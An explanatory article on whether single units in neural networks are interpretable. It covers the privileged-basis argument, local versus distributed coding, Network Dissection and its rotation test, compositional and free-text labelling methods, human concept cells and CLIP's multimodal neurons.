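# Individual units in neural networks as interpretable features

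## What a unit is and what is claimed about it

An artificial neural network computes by passing numbers through layers of simple units, also called neurons. Large networks contain hundreds of thousands of units or more, and nobody assigns them their jobs. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between units until the network's outputs are right. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that nothing in this process specifies what values the units between input and output should take.

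People who inspect trained networks keep finding single units that seem to stand for something they can name, such as lamps in photographs, a comic-book hero, or the end of a familiar phrase. If each unit had a readable meaning, interpretability researchers, who try to work out how networks arrive at their outputs, could follow a computation unit by unit. Much of the field came to doubt that this would work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes, and then disputes, the general belief that a language model's neurons are not an interpretable basis for analysis and that what the model represents may be spread across many of them. Both sides can cite experiments, and they disagree partly because those experiments often test different claims under the one word "interpretable".

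### Units, activations and directions

A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation on a given input.

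In convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, the weights form small grids called filters. The network slides each filter across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and computes one number at each position. These numbers form a map of activations. Researchers usually treat a filter and its map, together called a channel, as a single unit, because every position uses the same weights and so tests for the same pattern. When they report a single activation for a channel on a photograph, it is normally the maximum or average of the map.

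Transformers, the design behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector after layer i is

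rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of attention, mᵢ is the output of the feed-forward part, and r₀ is the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start. This running sum is the residual stream. The feed-forward part multiplies what it reads from the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce mᵢ. Its units are the entries in the middle, after the nonlinearity and before the second matrix.

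A direction is a weighted combination of units, for example 0.6 times the activation of one unit plus 0.8 times the activation of another. A single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight, so a layer with a thousand units has a thousand single-unit directions and infinitely many others. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether in one unit or in a combination. A language model may well have a feature for "the subject of this sentence is plural" without having a unit for it.

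### Why a layer's units are more than arbitrary coordinates

The usual reason given for starting with units, out of the many directions available, is that they form a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. Arora and colleagues take the notion from earlier work on transformers and trace it to operations that are not preserved when the coordinates are rotated.

The residual stream shows what it is like to lack such a basis. Suppose someone rotates all the vectors in the stream by the same amount, and then corrects every matrix that reads from the stream and every matrix that writes to it so as to undo the rotation. Apart from details of how some models rescale the stream, the network computes exactly the same function as before, although every coordinate of the stream now holds a different number. The architecture gives no reason to expect coordinate 300 of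 the stream to mean anything. (Training might still favour some coordinates, since common training algorithms adjust each weight at its own rate. That would be a side effect, with nothing in the design to require it.)

The same trick fails inside a feed-forward layer because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. If two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, the ReLU outputs 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The choice of coordinates therefore affects what the network computes, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with individual units.

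An elementwise nonlinearity gives a network an incentive to align features with its units, but the network can still lower its training error with features that run diagonally across them. Knowing about this incentive does help researchers choose which activations to study. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier studies that compared neurons with learned alternatives used the feed-forward layer's output, mᵢ, to represent the neurons. That output has already been multiplied by the second matrix, and no elementwise nonlinearity follows it, so its coordinates are inherently no more special than those of the residual stream.

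Research on units often uses two techniques, feature visualisation and ablation. Feature visualisation starts from a random image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation. The resulting image shows what activates the unit most strongly, and it may look nothing like an ordinary photograph. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value to see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a collection of inputs. The choice affects the result. If a unit's activation is usually around 2, setting it to zero gives the next layer a value that may never have occurred in training, and any damage to the output could come from that unusual value. Mean ablation keeps the unit's average contribution and removes only the information specific to the current input.

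### Local and distributed coding

The argument over single units began with real neurons, before any of these networks existed. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his associates reported that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled discussing the claim with Keffer Hartline, a fellow physiologist who had worked on the same kind of cell, as Barlow had. Barlow doubted that either of them had believed much of it at first.

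Barlow's 1972 paper "Single Units and Sensation" proposed a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology, set out as five "dogmas" that Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. According to the first, nervous function can be understood at the level of cells and their interactions, with nothing coarser or finer needed. Another is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the events that a word names. Barlow wrote this long before researchers recorded neurons in human patients that responded to one familiar person. His doctrine is milder than the caricature of one cell per grandmother, because several neurons are active in any one perception, much as several words make up a sentence.

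Jerome Feldman's *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) described the field as caught between two extremes, a "punctate" view with one neuron for each concept and a fully distributed, "holographic" view. The classic case for distribution appeared the same year in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). Its third chapter, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), gave the definitions that people still use. A local representation devotes one computing element to each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

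One argument for representing each concept as a pattern across many units concerns generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, its estimate of whether gorillas like onions shifts too. A network with one unit per animal needs an added mechanism to do this.

Their other argument is about efficiency, and it has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose that a network must record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions, using n units that are either on or off. A local code cuts the space into n small cells and gives each cell a unit. The number of positions it can tell apart along any one dimension then grows only as the kth root of n: in six dimensions, a million units distinguish ten steps. Now let each unit cover a large zone of radius r, and let the zones overlap. The code changes whenever the point crosses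 the edge of a zone, and a line through the space crosses a number of edges proportional to

n · rᵏ⁻¹

In six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's zone makes the combination of active units 32 times as precise, although each unit alone becomes less precise. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding and acknowledged two limits. It breaks down when many features are present at once, because each zone then contains several of them. It also suits only tasks in which neighbouring points should have similar effects, because those points activate nearly the same units.

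Smolensky's chapter in the second volume compared two coordinate systems for describing the state of a network. One lists the activation of every unit, and the other lists how strongly each meaningful pattern is present. In a purely linear network, the two descriptions obey laws of the same form, so neither has priority. Adding a nonlinearity at each unit breaks this equivalence. This is the privileged-basis argument, made some decades before it became known by that name. Smolensky did not take it as support for interpreting single units. In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987), he treated concepts as patterns over many units, with a single unit standing for something finer-grained than a concept. Much later, in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, he still held that individual neurons have no conceptual meaning.

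The distinction between local and distributed representation is not always sharp. Hinton and colleagues conceded that a local scheme in which activation spreads to related units is hard to tell apart from a distributed one, since many units are active in both. The remaining difference is that a local scheme has one particular unit that serves as a handle for the concept. They also expected specialised modules for different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module, and described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

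Under coarse coding, a unit responds to everything in a wide zone. If a researcher shows it pictures of dogs and little else from that zone, it looks like a dog unit. Both theories therefore predict that researchers will find units that respond to dogs, so finding one cannot decide between them. The modern form of the distributed view adds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) see ample evidence for superposition.

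### Six claims under one word

When researchers call a unit interpretable, or deny that it is, they may have any of these in mind:

1. The unit responds to a concept. Its activation is higher when the concept is present than when it is absent.
2. A label predicts its activation. Given a short description of the unit and an input that neither they nor the author of the label has seen, people (or another model) can say how active the unit will be.
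3. It has only one meaning. No unrelated kind of input also activates it strongly.
4. It writes or stores an association. Its output weights add something specific to what follows, such as a push towards "Paris" after a mention of the Eiffel Tower.
5. The model's behaviour depends on it. Ablating the unit changes what the model does.
6. Units are a better basis for explanation than the alternatives, such as random directions or the features that a separately trained network extracts.

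The last claim is about a whole layer or model, while the others are about individual units. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and one can easily be true while another is false, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a language model processes ten million tokens of text, of which 1,000 come from passages about lighthouses. A unit in one of its feed-forward layers is active on 900 of those 1,000 tokens and on 1 per cent of the rest. The unit is therefore ninety times as likely to be active on a token from a lighthouse passage as on any other token. But 1 per cent of the remaining 9,999,000 tokens is nearly 100,000, so fewer than one in a hundred of the unit's activations are in passages about lighthouses. Someone who used the label "lighthouses" to predict when the unit is active would miss almost every case.

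Suppose someone reads the other 100,000 tokens and finds that nearly all of them are closing brackets in code. The label "lighthouses, or closing brackets in code" now predicts the unit's activation very well, but it does so by listing two unrelated things, so the unit has more than one meaning.

If further training removed unit 2117's response to brackets, only lighthouses would activate it. That selectivity would come from its input weights, but its effect on later computation would depend on its output weights. If those were close to zero, or raised the score of every word in the vocabulary equally, the unit would detect lighthouses perfectly but store no association with them.

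If unit 2117 has output weights that favour "keeper" after "lighthouse", it stores that association, but the model may hardly depend on this copy of it. Suppose the intact model gives "keeper" a probability of 0.83. Setting the unit to its mean might lower that only to 0.81, because several dozen other units also favour "keeper".

If ablation instead cut the probability to 0.20, the model's behaviour on this phrase would depend on a single unit with a single meaning. This would be an ideal case for interpreting an individual unit, but the unit is only one among thousands. If most of the other units in the layer have no clear label, and a learned set of directions accounts for the same behaviours with fewer parts, then units are a worse basis than those directions for explaining the layer.

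A claim on this list can be true even if those above it are false. Ablating a unit that nobody can label may severely disrupt a model's output. Units could also be the better basis even if many of them have several meanings. Arora and colleagues base much of their case on how few units are needed to reproduce a behaviour, and those units may have quite different functions on other inputs.

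## Network Dissection and the matching of units to labelled concepts

To find out what a unit in an image network responds to, researchers used to collect the photographs that activated it most strongly and look for what they had in common. A person has to do this for every unit, and two people may see different things in the same photographs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They took images in which people had already marked the pixels that show a lamp, a dog or a wheel, and calculated how closely the area where each unit is active overlaps with the marked pixels for each concept. Their results mainly concern the claim that a unit responds to a concept. They also bear on whether units match concepts better than other directions in activation space do, which is part of the claim that units are a good basis for explanation.

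### Scoring a unit against a concept

The method needs images with detailed labels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, which covers about 1,200 concepts: scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and eleven colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most of the others to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers included only concepts with at least ten example images and left out 29 very general words such as "machine".

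Scoring a unit, which here means a whole channel, takes five steps:

1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of those positions. Each unit gets its own threshold, so units with generally large activations have no advantage.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image's labels. A late layer may produce a map of only 13 by 13 numbers, and interpolation fills in the values between them.
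4. Mark all the pixels at which the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
5. For every concept, divide the number of pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the concept's labelled area by the number that lie in at least one of them.

The result is called the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Here M is the unit's mask and L is the concept's labelled area, with pixels added up over all the images that have labels of the concept's kind. The score is 1 if the two areas coincide everywhere and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. If a unit exceeded 0.04 for several concepts, they kept only the label with the highest score. To compare layers, they counted how many concepts had at least one detector, so ten lamp detectors would add only one to the count. They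 called this count the number of unique detectors.

Suppose a unit's mask has 400 pixels, the labelled lamps have 600, and the two share 200. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the score is 200/800 = 0.25, which is very good. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out a few bus and aeroplane units that score above 0.25.

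Suppose the mask has 500 pixels, the concept has 1,000, and they share 71. The score is 71/1,429, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a detector for the concept. Yet 429 of its 500 active pixels, or 86 per cent, fall outside the concept, and the unit is inactive on 93 per cent of the concept's area.

### How much a passing score means

A unit is still unlikely to pass by chance. A random mask covering 0.5 per cent of all positions would score at most about 0.005 on any concept, an eighth of the cut-off, though choosing the best of some 1,200 concepts makes a chance match more likely, especially for concepts with few example images. The cut-off is lenient only if one takes "detector" literally, to mean a unit that is active on the concept and on little else.

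Two very different units can also get the same low score. If the mask in the last example had only 50 pixels, all of them inside the concept's 1,000, the score would again be 0.05. This might be a unit for dogs' noses, scored against "dog". Whenever it is active there is a dog, whereas the unit with 500 active pixels is usually active on something else.

Because the masks are so small, it is hard for concepts that fill large areas to pass. If a concept covered a fifth of the total image area, a mask of 0.5 per cent lying entirely inside it would score only 0.025. Loosening the activation threshold enlarges the masks and changes which labels match best. When Zhou and colleagues did this, more units got labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit was selective for paintings and another for horses at the usual threshold, but at looser ones "brown" was the best match for both. A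 Network Dissection label therefore describes a unit's strongest activations, and its weaker ones may need a different description.

Bau and colleagues reported that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. Their comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than the labels assigned to individual units.

A unit with a modest score can still carry a good deal of information about its concept. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to recognise scenes, including airfields, hangars and runways. The network had no labels for aeroplanes, but its unit 150 overlapped with them at an IoU of 0.09. In a different image collection, the unit's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from all the other classes with 85.6 per cent accuracy,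 with the two sides weighted equally. Equal weighting does not reflect how rare aeroplanes are in an ordinary mix of photographs, where false alarms could outnumber them, as with the imagined lighthouse unit. Ella Gale and colleagues later objected to the term "object detector" on similar grounds.

In the original study, Bau and colleagues also checked their labels against people's judgement. They used AlexNet, an early deep image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on the Places collection of scene photographs. Raters saw fifteen images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people who had described the units earlier, and others came from Network Dissection. The table combines these results with the breakdown by concept type that Zhou and colleagues added.

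| Layer | Units that people could interpret | Of these, colours, textures and materials | Of these, parts, objects and scenes | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 100 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 110 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 100 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 43 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

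The gap between the last two columns is widest in the first layer, largely because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units respond to, so these units are matched to the nearest available label. For one unit in the fourth layer, people wrote "horizontal lines", while the method's best match was "crosswalk". Zhou and colleagues listed other cases that a fixed set of concepts will miss, such as a unit for the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden, or a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which would score too low on "chair" to count. A unit that fails the test may therefore have a clear meaning that no label in the dataset captures.

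### Layers, architectures and training

The table also shows how the concepts change with depth. Colours, textures and materials make up nearly all the interpretable units in the first layer and fewer than a quarter in the last. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues found a similar trend within the final layers of VGG-16, a deeper network. Its last convolutional layer, with 512 units, matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). In a network that generates pictures of kitchens instead of taking images as input, the units that matched the most objects and parts were in the middle layers.

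Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau, Zhou and their co-authors took this as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable. But the layers also differ in width, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. They also trained a version of AlexNet with 768 units in its last convolutional layer instead of 256. It matched many more concepts with almost the same accuracy, but widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

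Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of single objects. The researchers think this is because a scene contains several objects, so representing stoves and cupboards helps a network recognise a kitchen. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaws made from photographs or to restore colour to grey images, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colour-restoring network received only grey images, and almost none of its units matched a colour. Units seem to match the concepts that help with the training task.

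Without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell from 50.0 to 49.2 per cent. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread during training, raised accuracy to 50.5 per cent but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's representation away from its units. This explanation is incomplete, because ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout and still ranked first among the architectures. Starting the training from different random weights made little difference to the number of detectors.

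A unit's label can also change when the network is trained on a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Two units that had matched dogs came to match horses and cows, and one that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 moved to a similar kind of object. The fur, outline or colour that dogs share with other things may therefore describe what a unit detects better than the label "dog" does.

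### The rotation test

All of these results assume that it makes sense to label individual units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had disputed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The usual way to interpret a unit was to find the images that activated it most. They did the same for random directions in a layer's activation space, first in a network that classifies handwritten digits and then in AlexNet. The images that scored highest along a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a unit. The top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the layer's space as a whole, and that units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

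Bau and colleagues saw that their score could test this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If concepts lie along most directions in a layer's space, any set of 256 perpendicular directions should match about as many concepts as the layer's 256 units do.
2. A random rotation of the layer's output replaces the units with such a set. It loses no information, because the next layer can undo it.
3. A large drop in the number of matched concepts after rotation would therefore mean that concepts do not lie along most directions, and that training has aligned some of them with the units.
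4. When they rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent.

They also rotated the layer in small steps, and the number of detectors fell as the angle increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of detectors dropped clearly in both. They also checked the second premise in practice by retraining the layers above a rotated and an unrotated copy. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. The later layers could therefore use the rotated version almost as well, which means that a network's accuracy does not indicate whether its units match concepts.

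Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference because they judged by eye from the few images with the highest activations, while the overlap score uses every labelled image. Zhou and colleagues found a direction in the rotated layer whose top images consistently showed heads. It looked as convincing as a single unit, but overlapped less with heads over the whole dataset. The top images for a direction can share an obvious theme even if most of its other activations are unrelated to that theme. Szegedy and colleagues had cautioned that their analysis did not explain a network's behaviour on the rest of its inputs.

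The rotation test is good evidence that units match nameable concepts more often than random directions do, at least in the convolutional networks the group tested. The exact figure of 80 per cent needs some care because it depends on a cut-off, so a match that falls from 0.045 to 0.035 counts as lost, just like one that disappears completely. The figure is also based on the number of different concepts matched, which would fall further than the number of matching directions if many rotated directions matched the same few concepts.

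Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction gives each unit a typical weight of about one sixteenth, so a unit that responds clearly to lamps makes up only a small part of the mixture. Units can therefore score higher than random directions without scoring higher than the best directions. A search for the combination of units that best matches "lamp" might well find one that scores higher than any single unit, and Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi made this kind of comparison in their work on Net2Vec. The test also does not show that the network uses the matching units to reach its answers. The Network Dissection group examined that question by removing units in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and in its 2020 study.

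### Combining concepts into formulas

Keeping only the highest-scoring label leaves out anything else the unit responds to. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, was active on both horses and dogs. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the overlap score but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many such formulas to try them all, so their search starts with the best single concepts, extends each by one concept in every possible way, keeps the ten highest-scoring formulas and repeats.

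They applied this to the last 512 units of a ResNet trained on scenes. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable because the longer formulas include the shorter ones as special cases. The individual formulas are more informative than the average. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, courts and stadiums but excludes football fields, scores 0.17, so the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

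A formula can also list unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 40 (31 per cent) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Another 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as kinds of tower. For 28 units, the words looked unrelated but the images had something in common. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails, for which Broden has no word. The remaining ten picked out a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. These are two researchers' judgements on one layer, but they show that a list of unrelated words does not prove that a unit has several meanings, because Broden may lack a word for what the unit detects.

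The same method worked on a text model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The units that were easiest to describe often stood for shortcuts. One was active when the second sentence contained words such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and it pushed the model towards "contradiction". Mu and Andreas also measured how accurate each model was on the inputs that activated a given unit. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with high overlap scores in the image network (a correlation of 0.31), but lower for such units in the text model (−0.60). A unit may be easy to describe because it does something too simple for the task.

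Later work has improved the search and made it less dependent on human labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. The older search had missed it for 9 per cent of the units in a ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet. But the better formulas hardly raise the score. The average went from 0.073 to 0.077 for the ResNet units on which the two searches disagreed, so the weak overlap is evidently not due to a poor search.

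Their comparison also turned up formulas that could not be fully tested on the dataset's images. For example, the older search described one unit as responding to ball pits or flowers, but not in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it cannot show whether the exception applies to them. La Rosa and Gilpin still treat a unit that scores below 0.04 as uninterpretable, eight years after Bau and colleagues introduced that threshold.

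Like Network Dissection, most of these formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each unit's activations into several ranges and searches for a separate formula in each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) combines this with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to any concept a user types in. For the strongest of five ranges, the average score in a ResNet was slightly higher with the model's labels (0.079) than with human ones (0.070).

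In the same experiment, the best formula covered on average 18 per cent (with human labels) or 21 per cent (with the model's labels) of the area where a unit's activation was in the strongest range. The formula therefore missed about four-fifths of the strongest activity. The worked example, with 86 per cent off the concept, is close to the average case.

### Labels in free text

Other researchers gave up lists of concepts altogether. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, presented MILAN, a system that writes a phrase for each unit. They showed people the fifteen images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units and trained a captioning model on them. For a new unit with top image regions E, MILAN searches for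 the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability of that description for any unit at all. Subtracting the second term, with λ set to 0.2, favours specific phrases over ones that would fit almost anything.

MILAN's descriptions of units in networks left out of its training scored 0.31 to 0.38 for textual similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection's labels. MILAN could name splashes of water, which the older methods had no label for. But it also misidentified brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Hernandez and colleagues presented these scores as a sanity check of the captioning model, not as direct evidence that the descriptions are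 reliable. A newer captioner, *DeViL* (2023), scored 0.382 on the same kind of data, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. Such agreement shows only that a system describes a unit's top fifteen images as a person would, so if those images are misleading about the unit, the system's description will be too.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without using human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For each image in a large collection, the method records a unit's average activation and CLIP's score for each of 20,000 common English words. It then labels the unit with the word whose scores best match the pattern of the unit's activations across the collection, giving extra weight to images that activate the unit strongly. Labelling five layers of a ResNet takes about four minutes.

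Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on output units, where the correct label is the name of a class. With the same images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect named the exact class for 58 per cent of the output units they could check, and Network Dissection for 44 per cent. Output units are an easy case, since training ties each to one class. For 500 randomly chosen units, they judged about 65 per cent of the descriptions to be a good match.

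CLIP-Dissect is faster and more flexible because it ignores where in the image a unit is active. It averages the activation map into one number, so a unit for boats and a unit for the water around them could easily receive the same label. Network Dissection and its compositional successors can tell such units apart, but they need a mask for every concept. In their open-vocabulary work, La Rosa and Gilpin treat the two approaches as complementary, one measuring location and the other correlation, and note that there is no established protocol for comparing them.

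## Units that respond to one concept in photographs, drawings and text

An overlap score works for concepts that fill an area of an image. It would miss a unit that responds to photographs of an actress, a sketch of her and her written name, because these share no shape, colour or texture. Neuroscientists reported cells of this kind in the human brain in 2005. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described similar units in an artificial network and compared them to the human cells.

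### Recordings from human patients

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded single neurons in eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in long-term memory, to find where the seizures began. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response.

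The electrodes recorded 993 signals, each from one neuron or from a few that could not be distinguished. Both are called "cells" here. Of the 993 cells, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One cell fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston alone, but not for photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name, but not for pictures of Catwoman that did not show her. Only eight of the 132 cells responded to both an individual and that individual's written name.

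Some of these cells responded to two people, or to a person and an object, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that they were "grandmother cells", each responding to one person and nothing else. Half an hour of recording also covers only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise, so finding a picture that activates a cell in that time suggests that each cell responds to several things.

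Some rough arithmetic supports this last point. Suppose that a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and that each cell responds to just one of them. A set of 94 pictures would then include the right one for fewer than one cell in a hundred. With 47 cells in an average session, most sessions would find no responsive cell at all, whereas the researchers found more than six per session. (Cells may favour famous or familiar subjects, which would narrow the gap.)

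The researchers also rejected a fully distributed code, because the responsive cells reacted to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures on average. They concluded that the code is sparse and explicit, meaning that one could in principle tell which person is present from a very small number of cells.

Researchers still disagree about how much appearance affects these cells' responses. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, a later study from Quian Quiroga's group that included written and spoken names, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that cells in this region tend not to represent sensory features. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe that as the classical view in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*. They report that cells in the amygdala and hippocampus, two of the areas recorded in 2005, encode a face's identity by its features.

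### How CLIP is trained, and which units the researchers studied

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units like these in CLIP, the model that CLIP-Dissect later used to label units in other networks. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture I and a text t into two vectors of the same length. The model scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, write this as

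sim(I, t) = ⟨M_image(I), M_text(t)⟩ / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

where M_image and M_text are the two encoders. Training uses pictures from the internet with their captions. It raises the score of pairs that belong together relative to the score of mismatched pairs. To use the finished model as a classifier, one encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for every class and picks the sentence that best matches the picture.

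Captions often name things that a list of visible objects would leave out, such as who is speaking at a rally or which city a street is in. Goh and colleagues think this is why CLIP's image encoder develops such abstract units. The text encoder already represents topics to some extent, and the image encoder can match captions better if it has visual counterparts for those topics.

The team studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP. They did most of the detailed work on a mid-sized version with about 2,560 units in that layer. Here, a unit that responds to text is responding to a picture of the text, and the text encoder is not involved.

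They started with the photographs that activated each unit most, and with thousands of English words rendered as images. They also used feature visualisation, which has trouble with units that respond to very different sorts of image, since it tends either to show only one sort or to mix them into nonsense. Their remedy, faceted feature visualisation, steers the generated image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text:

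1. Collect images of the theme and train a simple linear classifier to tell them from other images, using the activations of an early layer. Call the classifier's weights w.
2. Split the network in two. The first part, g, turns an image x into the early layer's activations, and the second part, f, turns those into the activation of the unit under study.
3. Adjust the image to maximise

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

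The first term is the unit's activation, as in ordinary feature visualisation. In the second term, the gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much increasing each early activation would raise the unit's activation, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Theme-like activity therefore raises the image's score only if it also helps to activate the unit. With the face theme, the images for emotion units showed smiles, tears and wide-eyed shock.

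Since the researcher chooses the theme, these images show what could activate a unit, not what usually does. Photographs sampled across the unit's whole range of activation are better evidence of what usually activates it. For three units, the team divided this range into equal steps and collected a fixed number of images for each step, searching through millions to fill the extreme ones. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit.

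### People, places and emotions

Unit 244 of the mid-sized model, the "Spider-Man" unit, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume and of spiders, to comic-book drawings and to the written word "spider". It also responds to his civilian identity, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. By comparison, a unit that detects human faces in an older image classifier does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

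The person unit that the researchers examined most closely responds to Donald Trump, the only individual for whom they found a unit in every version of CLIP. They labelled about 650 images across the unit's range of activations. Over 90 per cent of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and political slogans. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the unit more weakly. Subjects such as rappers, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King and rainbow flags produced the lowest activations.

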